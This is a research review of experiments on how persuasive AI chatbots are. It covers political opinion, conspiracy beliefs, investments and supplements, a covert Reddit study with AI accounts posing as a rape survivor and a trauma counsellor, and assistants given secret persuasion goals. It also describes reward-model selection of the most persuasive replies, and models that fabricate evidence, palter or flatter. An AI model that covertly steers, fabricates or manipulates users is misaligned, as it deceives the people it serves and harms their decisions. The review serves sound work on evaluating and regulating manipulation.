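Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than 1 percentage point. Comparing that figure with the result of a chatbot experiment is risky, because the people and the questions differ. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, therefore tested a video and chatbots in the same experiment. In August 2025 they showed some Americans a 30 to 60 second video of an advocate arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the question with one of four models, and a control group watched something unrelated. The conversation raised support for the policy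 by 20.3 percentage points and the video by 13.5.

Conversations with chatbots that argued against a minimum wage increase had an effect of 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video. The video figure is weaker evidence because the researchers adapted it from a result in one of their earlier studies after a technical fault left participants looking at a blank page.

They tested newer models that November. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8), though the margins of error overlap.

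The chatbots had more time to persuade people than the video did. A typical conversation in August ran to seven turns, with more than 600 words from the chatbot, so the experiment partly compares a lot of persuasion with a little. The short video still moved opinion by 13.5 points in a survey, while real advertising moves votes by less than 1 point. Views on college fees are no doubt easier to change than a choice of president, but the survey setting probably inflates the effect of anything shown in it, including the chatbots.

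An earlier study by the same group, using older models, found no clear difference between AI and human-made advertisements. Chen and colleagues conclude that general progress in AI has made models substantially more persuasive. The case for alarm depends most on this conclusion, which relies on comparing separate experiments. The four newer models also differed a good deal in persuasiveness, so general ability can't be the only factor. Vargiu and Nai report that in a study of nearly 77,000 people, a chatbot tuned purely for persuasion moved opinions by an estimated 16 points.

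### Against people who are good at persuading

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared models with human persuaders. Models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers normally spread), which is indistinguishable from zero, but results varied considerably between studies. The average is a fair summary of early research but a poor guide to current chatbots, because most of the comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, several used GPT-3, and the search for studies ended in May 2025.

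Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers to ten two-option quiz questions and paid other people to talk them into a particular answer. Some quiz takers chatted with one of these human persuaders, some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a control group worked alone. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

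Participants chose the option that Claude argued for 67.5 per cent of the time, against 59.9 per cent for the human persuaders. Claude was better than the humans at both helping and misleading participants. People working alone got 70 per cent of their answers right. Accuracy fell to 62 per cent when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55 per cent when Claude did.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on. It was about 13 points on the first question and fell by roughly 1 point with each further question, which would leave it at about 4 points by the tenth. Most of this decline came from the questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had confidently rejected one of these false arguments, they followed Claude 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6 per cent. They did not lose trust in human persuaders in this way. In a follow-up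 with another model, DeepSeek v3, the lead shrank in much the same way and was not statistically significant overall, although the researchers had to reuse the human comparison from the earlier experiment.

This is good evidence for the vigilance Mercier describes, and for Stafford's expectation that people stop trusting a model that misleads them. But this persuader was unusually easy to catch, because it was wrong about half the time, on questions where people sometimes knew the answer. People would have far fewer chances to catch an assistant that gave sound advice for months and slanted one recommendation about pensions.

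*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) has the strongest result supporting people alarmed about AI persuasion. The study compared AI with ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, had three weeks' notice, and were paid for preparing and for doing well. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, and a control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

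| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching did not significantly improve their results. Debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI produced almost 300 in an instant. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it no longer did better than the coached debaters.

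The experiments also compared the AI with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at persuading people to donate real money to Save the Children. The AI was more than three times as effective. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI won't outdo trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest. Giving to a children's charity hardly counts as that, so the result doesn't refute their prediction, but it does make it look less safe. A fair objection is that every comparison took place in typed text, which meant the canvassers couldn't use their faces and voices as they normally do but didn't handicap the AI.

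### What is left a few weeks later

Lin and colleagues contacted their American participants again more than a month after the conversation, and 84 per cent responded. The gap in candidate preference between the two groups had shrunk to about a quarter of its original size, too small to distinguish from zero.

The widely quoted figure of one third comes from a different calculation, which the researchers had chosen in advance because it can detect smaller effects. They measured how much of each person's change straight after the conversation remained at the follow-up. On average, someone who had moved by 10 points was still 3.4 points from where they had started. If everyone who didn't respond to the follow-up had gone back to their old view, the 3.4 points would fall to 2.5.

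However, this method counts every change of mind, including any that the chatbot did not cause. A woman who reconsiders Harris merely because a survey made her write about healthcare would count as evidence of lasting persuasion. The researchers think this is unlikely to matter much, since only minutes separated the two ratings. Between a quarter and a third of the effect may last a month, but the direct test was inconclusive.

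Other follow-up studies provide no stronger evidence. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot's influence on moral judgements was still present after two weeks, but the study had only about fifty participants, and the result was barely statistically significant after two outliers were removed.

A lasting change of opinion doesn't guarantee action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes conversations that changed behaviour such as signing petitions, but the size of the effect on attitudes did not predict the size of the effect on behaviour. An 8-point shift on a survey scale therefore can't be read as a measure of votes or sales, and a chatbot that barely changes opinions might still get people to act.

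### The covert experiment on Reddit

In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion outside a survey by running AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. The accounts posted well over a thousand comments without disclosing that a model had written them. Some posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For one group of comments, another model guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts to personalise the reply.

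According to the researchers' draft, the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI, and its moderators learned of the experiment only after it was over. They made it public in April 2025. Users objected that nobody had asked for their consent, Reddit threatened legal action, and the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The researchers then decided not to publish because of how they had obtained the results, not because anyone had shown the numbers to be wrong. As a result, the study never went through a journal's review.

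The experiment was more realistic than most because nobody paid the forum's users to read the comments, they could scroll past any they disliked, and competing replies surrounded each one. It is therefore some evidence that AI arguments can persuade people in ordinary online discussion. But people go to r/ChangeMyView to have their views challenged, so they are an unusual audience. Users award deltas publicly and can do so for a partial change of view, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. The human comparison group was not randomly assigned, since ordinary users choose which posts to answer and how much effort to make. And when the AI posed as a trauma counsellor, there is no way to tell whether the argument or the false identity persuaded the reader.

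### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to the situation that worries Marcus, an everyday assistant with a slant. They built their own chatbot, with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from three US states. For four weeks people simply got used to it. Then the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight more weeks:

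- One group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- Another group used the ordinary assistant throughout.
- The remaining group also used the ordinary assistant, and at the end had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

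Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Opinion on a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by roughly 1 percentage point after the hidden persuasion and by 21 points after the open conversation. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect of the hidden persuasion grew over time.

The main obstacle was getting basic income to come up. The researchers had picked the subject because it touches on jobs, money and AI, and they expected almost everyone to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They added an economics story to the app's daily digest and suggested economic topics on its home page, but 40 per cent of the group still never saw basic income mentioned. A chatbot that forces the subject risks being noticed, as xAI's Grok was in May 2025 when it inserted claims about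 a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball.

Low exposure explains only part of why the hidden campaign had a smaller effect than the open conversation. If the entire effect came from the 60 per cent who saw a mention, it would average about 0.057 standard deviations among them, a sixth of the open conversation's effect. The secret instructions allowed the assistant only one passing remark per relevant session, and people who encountered the topic had, on average, only a handful of such sessions. The comparison slightly favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect within minutes, before any of it could fade. Even if two thirds of that effect later disappeared, about 7 points would remain, compared with 1 for the hidden campaign.

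This is the sceptics' best evidence. One of the researchers, Kalla, also co-wrote the comparison with campaign advertisements, which warned that persuasive models could threaten democratic societies. Velez and colleagues conclude that an AI company would have to argue openly to persuade people meaningfully, which would be easier to regulate and more likely to annoy customers. That seems right for political causes that users seldom raise. It is less convincing for subjects that users bring up themselves, such as which pension fund to choose, because the assistant does not have to wait for an opening, as the basic-income assistant did for weeks.

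A smaller test in the same project suggests that a slanted assistant can influence people once the conversation reaches the subject it is slanted on. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant, which had instructions to present social media favourably to some of them. Views moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

### From a survey to an electorate

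Survey experiments remove most of the obstacles a chatbot would face in persuading a voter. Participants are paid to pay attention, so unlike people at home, they have a reason to continue when they lose interest. The researchers choose the topic, so everyone in the treated group hears the argument. Nobody from the other side replies before participants answer the final question. A referee of the Lin study added that people who agree to chat with an AI for a survey may be more open to it than most.

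Surveys can also understate the danger. Velez and colleagues point out that participants talk to an unfamiliar chatbot once, whereas a real assistant may draw on months of conversations and a good deal of trust. Their own experiment included both, which makes its small result more informative.

The estimate that chatbots win over voters more cheaply than traditional campaigning comes from an earlier study involving Kalla, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025). The study treats persuasion as two steps, since a voter has to receive a message before accepting it. The estimate is meant to account for the first step by including the cost of getting people to the chatbot. The study still concludes that chatbots "likely do not pose a substantial persuasion threat to democratic societies" for now, because it is hard to expose large numbers of people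 to them, but that the risk is likely to grow as more people use them.

The effect on a whole electorate can be estimated by multiplying three numbers:

lasting shift = average shift among people reached × share of voters reached × share of the shift that persists

The table applies this to an electorate of one million. All the inputs are invented. The first column shows what happens if a reader takes a survey result at face value.

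| Invented inputs | Survey taken at face value | A campaign's own chatbot | A popular assistant with a slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift in vote share | 10 points | 10 points | 1 point |
| Share of voters reached | 100 per cent | 1 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Share of the shift that persists | All | One third | One third |
| Votes changed | 100,000 | About 330 | About 1,330 |

The campaign's chatbot is ten times as persuasive as the assistant but changes only a quarter as many votes, because it reaches far fewer people. The largest effects in experiments therefore do not necessarily indicate the largest danger. The sceptics' argument is stronger for a campaign that has to find its own listeners, especially since the rival campaign can also run a chatbot and cancel some of the 330 votes. A popular assistant already has listeners, and few competitors reach as many people.

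The assistant's column depends heavily on the assumed shift of 1 point, which is close to what Velez and colleagues measured. Their 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 points in the intended one. If the shift were 3.7 points, the slanted assistant would change almost 5,000 votes. If it were zero or less, the assistant would gain none.

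## Whether facts, personal tailoring or falsehoods make AI persuasive

If chatbots persuade people by exploiting personal data, privacy law is the obvious remedy. If they do it by inventing facts, regulators should worry about accuracy, and if persuasive skill grows with a model's size, regulators should watch the largest models. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested these explanations in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. In that study, a chatbot tuned purely for persuasion moved opinions by an estimated 16 points.

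Their preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), describes the method in full. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing, and then had a conversation of two to ten turns with a model that tried to change it. Afterwards they rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions and whether it had personal data about the participant, to estimate the effect of each.

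Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message. With GPT-4o, conversation was 41 per cent more persuasive than the message, and with GPT-4.5 it was 52 per cent more persuasive. After a month, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained.

### Size, training and instructions

| Change to the chatbot | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
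| A reward model choosing the replies, open models | 2.3 |
| A reward model choosing the replies, companies' own models | 0.6 |
| Training on persuasive conversations | 0.3, not significant |
| Instructions to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal data about the listener | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave open models of very different sizes the same conversational training. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness, because differences in post-training can obscure the effect of size. For example, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's opinions by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6, though the two are apparently the same size. That gap is about what the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power, but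 it came from post-training whose details OpenAI hasn't published.

The researchers then tried post-training aimed at persuasion itself. Their first method had a model imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, which did little. The second used a reward model, a separate model that scores possible replies. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a listener's opinion would move, and then used it like this:

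1. The participant sends a message.
2. The persuading model drafts at least 12 different replies.
3. The reward model reads the conversation so far and predicts how persuasive each draft would be.
4. The system sends the draft with the highest score and discards the others.

Suppose a commuter objects to a congestion charge because she needs her car for work. The persuading model writes three drafts, one expressing sympathy, one about a nurse whose bus now arrives on time, and one with journey times before and after a charge in another city. If the reward model predicts that these would leave her support at 46, 48 and 51, she sees only the last one. The persuading model is not trained further in this process, so the whole gain comes from picking the best of its drafts.

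Using a reward model raised a small version of Meta's Llama from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The study's headline figure, an increase in persuasiveness of up to 51 per cent from post-training, is a relative gain and amounts to only a few points on the scale. Companies' models gained less, possibly because their drafts were more alike, so the reward model had less variety to select from.

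This is a problem for regulation based on model size. Altman described a threshold set by computing power to the Senate as the "easy rule", but it would not cover a small model with a good reward model attached.

Instructions had a similar effect. Each chatbot received one of eight prompts. The plainest, which just told it to be as persuasive as it could, moved people by 8.3 points on average. A prompt to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, the 27 per cent gain the study reports for prompting. Some techniques that campaigners regard well did worse than the plain prompt, including moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out a person's views at length before making any argument.

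### Why studies of personal tailoring disagree

Hackenburg's team tested personalisation in several ways. They gave models the participant's starting opinion and reasons, trained them on conversations that also included facts such as age, education and party, and built a reward model that used all this information to choose replies. No method added more than 1 point.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes two other studies that had suggested personal tailoring has a much larger effect. Matz and colleagues (2024) ran four studies with 1,788 people, on subjects such as exercise, the environment and charity, and found that messages ChatGPT had tailored to people's preferences were more influential than untailored ones. Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate with either GPT-4 or a human, and found a large advantage for GPT-4 when it had personal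 data. By contrast, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested political messages that GPT-4 had tailored to people's demographic and political details, and found no significant advantage over its generic messages.

| Study | Format | Comparison | Result for personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Written messages | Messages without tailoring | More influential |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Written messages | Generic messages from the same model | No significant difference |
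| Salvi and colleagues | Conversation | Humans without personal data | 81 per cent higher odds of persuasion |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Conversation | Similar chatbots without the data | 0.4 points more persuasive |

The result from Salvi and colleagues is the easiest to misread. Its 81 per cent is an increase in odds, so if human debaters persuaded 30 people in 100, GPT-4 would persuade about 44. More importantly, the study compared GPT-4, which had personal data, with humans who did not, so some of the advantage may come from GPT-4 rather than from the data. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data would isolate the effect of personalisation, and the 2025 experiments used this kind of comparison to get their 0.4 points.

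Format probably matters too. In a conversation, even a chatbot that starts with no data soon learns what the person thinks and can respond to it. The commuter has already told the chatbot that she needs her car, so knowing her age and party adds little. A written message can't adapt to the reader's replies, which may be why tailoring did more in the Matz studies. But Hackenburg and Margetts also used written messages and found no benefit from tailoring, so format can't be the full explanation. Their messages were about political issues, and a person's age or party may be a poor guide to which policy argument would persuade them. A preference that bears directly on exercise or giving may be a better guide to which arguments would work on those topics.

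Part of the disagreement comes from weak tests. Hölbling and colleagues found only one study in their review that explicitly tested personalisation. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes three experiments on political persuasion in which every chatbot personalised its answers. A later analysis of the conversations picked out personalisation as the most effective strategy, but it could show only a correlation because no group had received generic answers. The researchers added such a group in a fourth experiment.

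None of this shows what a chatbot could do with months of a person's conversations. *Tailored to you* (2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, came closer by having 992 people ask a model for advice every day for five days. Some of the models remembered earlier conversations, some used answers from a survey, and the rest did neither. Several changes in how people related to the AI came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation, though people with personalised models differed in how they sought advice and shared information. The study didn't measure persuasion on an issue, and five days is a short time to build trust. If people tell a personalised assistant more about themselves, that information could later be used to persuade them.

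The evidence is against the fear associated with Cambridge Analytica, that a campaign can change a voter's opinions by using a few facts about her. It is much less relevant to companion chatbots that know their users well, such as one that knows a widow finds Sundays hard.

### Counting the claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think facts explain most of what made the AI persuasive. They used GPT-4o to count the checkable factual claims in each conversation, a measure they called information density. "Traffic fell by 15 per cent in the first year" counts as a claim, but "the charge would help the city" is too vague. GPT-4o's totals closely matched those of professional fact-checkers.

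Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Information density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across all the chatbot versions the study tested, and 75 per cent among companies' own models. Newer models may make even more claims. The chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) made about 2.9 times as many claims per message with the same persuasion prompt, although that study did not compare the models directly.

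The researchers assigned the prompts at random, so the instruction to use facts caused the extra persuasion. It is harder to establish whether the claims themselves persuaded people, because such an instruction probably also makes replies longer, better organised and more confident, and any of these could help. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but it was based on only eight prompts and had a 95 per cent interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

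The later contest with elite debaters has the same weakness. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12 and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. But the limit also reduced the AI's word count and pace, so the drop in claims may not explain the lost lead. Coaching led the debaters to make 54 per cent more claims without making them significantly more persuasive. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the increase was only 1.6 claims. At 0.3 points each, they would have added about half a point, which the experiment had no realistic chance of detecting.

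### Taking the facts away

A better test is to remove the facts and see how much persuasion remains, which researchers have done with conspiracy theories. The work began with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons, then had GPT-4 Turbo answer those reasons with evidence. Among 2,044 believers, belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the AI's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

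The journal Science has since attached a warning to this paper. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error added stray rows to the public data. The researchers say the corrected results match the originals in direction, significance and approximate size. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the findings in two experiments. The central result still seems reliable, though the exact figures from 2024 are less so.

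In *Just the Facts* (2026), the same team (Costello, Pennycook and Rand) repeated the conversation with 1,290 believers, changing one feature at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
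| Participants told that this was a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence or reasoning was clearly weaker. It told more stories and appealed more to empathy, and its effect was about two thirds smaller. Since the researchers assigned the versions at random, this is good evidence that factual argument causes much of the change, at least for conspiracy theories. The study can't separate the effect of facts from that of reasoning, because the instruction ruled out both. The other versions had similar results, but the study could have missed differences smaller than 6 or 7 points.

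A second experiment compared a full conversation with a single message that answered the person's own reasons. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, 11.8 after the message and 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic. The message was thoroughly personalised, but it drew on what the person had said about the question instead of a demographic profile.

The results for short replies count against the idea that more claims always persuade more. These replies contained about 18 claims per conversation instead of 26. At 0.3 points per claim, that should have reduced the AI's effect by roughly 2.6 points. The estimated effect was instead 2.7 points stronger, with an interval from 1.5 points weaker to 6.9 points stronger. Both results could be right, because beliefs about conspiracies may not respond to argument as policy opinions do. Neither number establishes a general rule, but claims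 that answer a person's actual reasons probably persuade more than extra claims that don't.

Facts may also matter less for getting people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues note that information-dense conversations, which were the best at changing attitudes, were less effective at producing political action in an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. The AI that raised more than the professional canvassers for Save the Children was instructed to explain what a donation achieves. But participants rated it furthest ahead of the canvassers on helping them plan how to follow through and on leading them from small commitments to larger ones.

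### Whether false claims persuade better than true ones

In the 2025 experiments, a model with web search rated the accuracy of all 466,769 claims and judged 81 per cent accurate. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. The share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower for the more persuasive version of GPT-4o than for the older one. When the more persuasive version was prompted to give facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other prompts. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt made 22 claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. The average chatbot in the study made about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

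One explanation is that falsehoods persuade better, because a statistic can be invented to fit the argument. Another is that a model instructed to produce more facts runs out of accurate ones and starts making mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues lean towards the second. When they told one large model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. They also found no sign that inaccurate claims increased persuasion after adjusting for the total number of claims.

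However, the fabrication test was weak. The chatbot already made some inaccurate claims, and instructing it to fabricate raised their share by only 2.5 percentage points.

The debating study supports the bleaker conclusion that falsehoods persuade about as well as truths. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether listeners felt their partner had lied, and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot.

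People might still learn to distrust a source that is often wrong. In the quiz experiment with Claude, they became warier after catching it in a false argument. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, show how much this depends on seeing the correct answers. Participants discussed five questions about science, logic and probability with a model that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. Those who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned to follow the reliable model 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Those who didn't see the answers followed the always-wrong model 48 per cent of the time and the always-right one 38 per cent.

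True arguments had an advantage only when people were already very confident of their answer. The vigilance Mercier describes therefore seems to work best where people already know something about the subject or soon discover their mistakes. A saver who takes bad pension advice, by contrast, may not find out for twenty years. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success.

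### Talking people into conspiracy theories

The debunking experiments did not show whether the same method could also increase belief in conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 3,996 Americans in total. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. The first three studies used different versions of GPT-4o.

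| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued against the theory | Change when it argued for the theory | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 points | +13.6 points | 26.5 per cent |
| Standard | −12.9 points | +11.9 points | 22.8 per cent |
| Told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 points | +4.6 points | 5.9 per cent |

On average, the standard model was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at correcting them. People rated the AI as more informative, and its arguments as stronger, when it promoted a theory than when it corrected one. This undermines Stafford's hope that truth has a built-in advantage, at least within a single conversation.

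Telling the model to be accurate removed almost two thirds of its power to mislead and had no detectable effect on its power to correct. Part of the drop came from the model not promoting the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to, often because it began setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64 per cent of the standard model's effect, or between 7 and 8 points.

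Most of that remaining effect did not depend on outright lies. A model can also mislead with true statements, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. For example, it could say that the American flag appears to ripple in film of the moon landing, but leave out that the astronauts were moving the pole. In the standard version, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points.

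False claims seem to have helped here, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found no benefit from fabrication. The difference may be due to the topic. Both sides of an argument about congestion charges can draw on plenty of real evidence, so inventing more gains little. A false theory has less real evidence behind it, so invented evidence can add more. The instruction to be accurate may also have made the model sound more cautious, in which case removing the lies explains only part of the drop in persuasiveness.

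The fourth study tested newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points with 41 per cent of its claims false, Grok 4 by 20.9 points with 82 per cent false, and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1 points with 89 per cent false. The model with the smallest share of false claims raised belief the most, but three models are too few to establish a pattern. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

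Truth had some advantages. In the first study, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. People were also much more willing to post against a theory after a debunking than to post in favour of one after being misled. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting level. But that correction came immediately, from researchers who knew exactly what the AI had made up. Outside the study, somebody would have to notice that a person had been misled and then reach them.

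### Argument that people cannot check

Much of this looks like rational persuasion. The chatbots gave reasons, and in the conspiracy experiments most of the effect disappeared when they didn't. The evidence suggests that chatbots persuade by offering argument after argument, some of them unreliable, more than by the hypnotic influence or exploitation of hidden weaknesses that people alarmed by AI persuasion often imagine.

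Rational persuasion uses evidence that the person can examine and reject. In the debating study, the AI made about 37 claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds, including the time the listener spent reading and typing. Hardly anyone could check them at that rate. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why the number of claims matters. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that moves a particular person. Both are fairly ordinary ways to persuade. But listeners may also assume that a long list means a strong case, without weighing the claims themselves. Even if every claim were true, a chatbot that relied on this would be exploiting a mental shortcut, which is a manipulative method under Google DeepMind's account.

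A model that gets a figure wrong when supplying evidence misinforms people but doesn't deceive them, since deception is deliberate. An operator who instructs it to invent evidence is using it to deceive. The reward model falls between these cases. No one asked for falsehoods, but when it selected the replies it rated most likely to change minds, the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. A company that selected replies for sales or subscriptions could also reduce accuracy without intending to, and would find out only if it measured accuracy too.

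## What happens when AI is instructed to manipulate people

In most persuasion experiments, a chatbot simply argued for one side. To test manipulation, researchers have to give the AI an aim the person doesn't know about and see what the person decides. They also need a comparison, ideally the same chatbot without the secret aim.

### Nine experiments on policies, investments and supplements

The largest project of this kind comes from Google DeepMind, which uses the method to test its new models. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They ran nine experiments, one in each country on each of three subjects: public policy, investments and health supplements. The model was Gemini 3 Pro. Each experiment had three randomly assigned groups of roughly equal size:

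- **Explicit steering:** the model had a secret goal, such as getting the person to favour a risky fund, and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
- **Non-explicit steering:** the model had a secret goal but no instructions to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or make things up.
- **Cards:** participants didn't talk to an AI and instead read information cards that also favoured one side.

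Participants rated their views from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of at least five exchanges. After the conversation, they also had a chance to act. For example, a British participant who had discussed police use of live facial recognition could sign a petition and donate part of a £3 bonus to a campaign group. In the investment experiments, people divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, then decided whether to see a financial adviser and whether to stake a small real bonus on their portfolio. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements and could trade some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, but participants learned this only at the end.

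The researchers measured belief change in two ways. Among people who started on the opposite side from the AI's goal, they counted those who crossed the midpoint of the scale. Among people who started neutral or on the AI's side, they counted those who moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale, for instance from 60 to 80.

The table gives odds ratios compared with the cards, with explicit steering first and non-explicit steering second.

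| Outcome | Public policy | Investments | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's side | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Moved further towards the AI's side | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Signed a petition or asked to see an adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Gave up or staked money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The AI changed beliefs most on investments. Under explicit steering, 65 per cent of people who had first preferred the other fund switched, compared with 35 per cent of those who read the cards. The effects on behaviour were smaller. The AI clearly increased the share of people who signed a petition, from 34 to about 40 per cent, and the share who staked their bonus, from 52 to 60 or 62 per cent. The differences in donations, supplement trials and requests for advice were small enough to be due to chance.

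Even the result on staking money is hard to interpret, because people staked the bonus on whichever portfolio they had chosen. Some may have done so because discussing the decision made them more confident, not because the AI persuaded them to choose its preferred fund.

On health, the model without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards at strengthening people's preferences. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from people who had tried the supplements, so this result doesn't show that people are harder to manipulate about their health. Participants also found the health chatbot repetitive and less knowledgeable than the others. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on medical topics may have made the chatbot stick closely to the information in its instructions.

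Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. Indian participants were more likely to sign, seek advice or give up money in the policy and health experiments, even though their existing views strengthened less. A company that tested a model only on Americans could therefore misjudge its effect elsewhere.

### More manipulative replies, similar outcomes

To measure Gemini's propensity to manipulate, the researchers had another model check its replies in the policy experiments for eight manipulative cues. These included appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies under explicit steering and 8.8 per cent under non-explicit steering.

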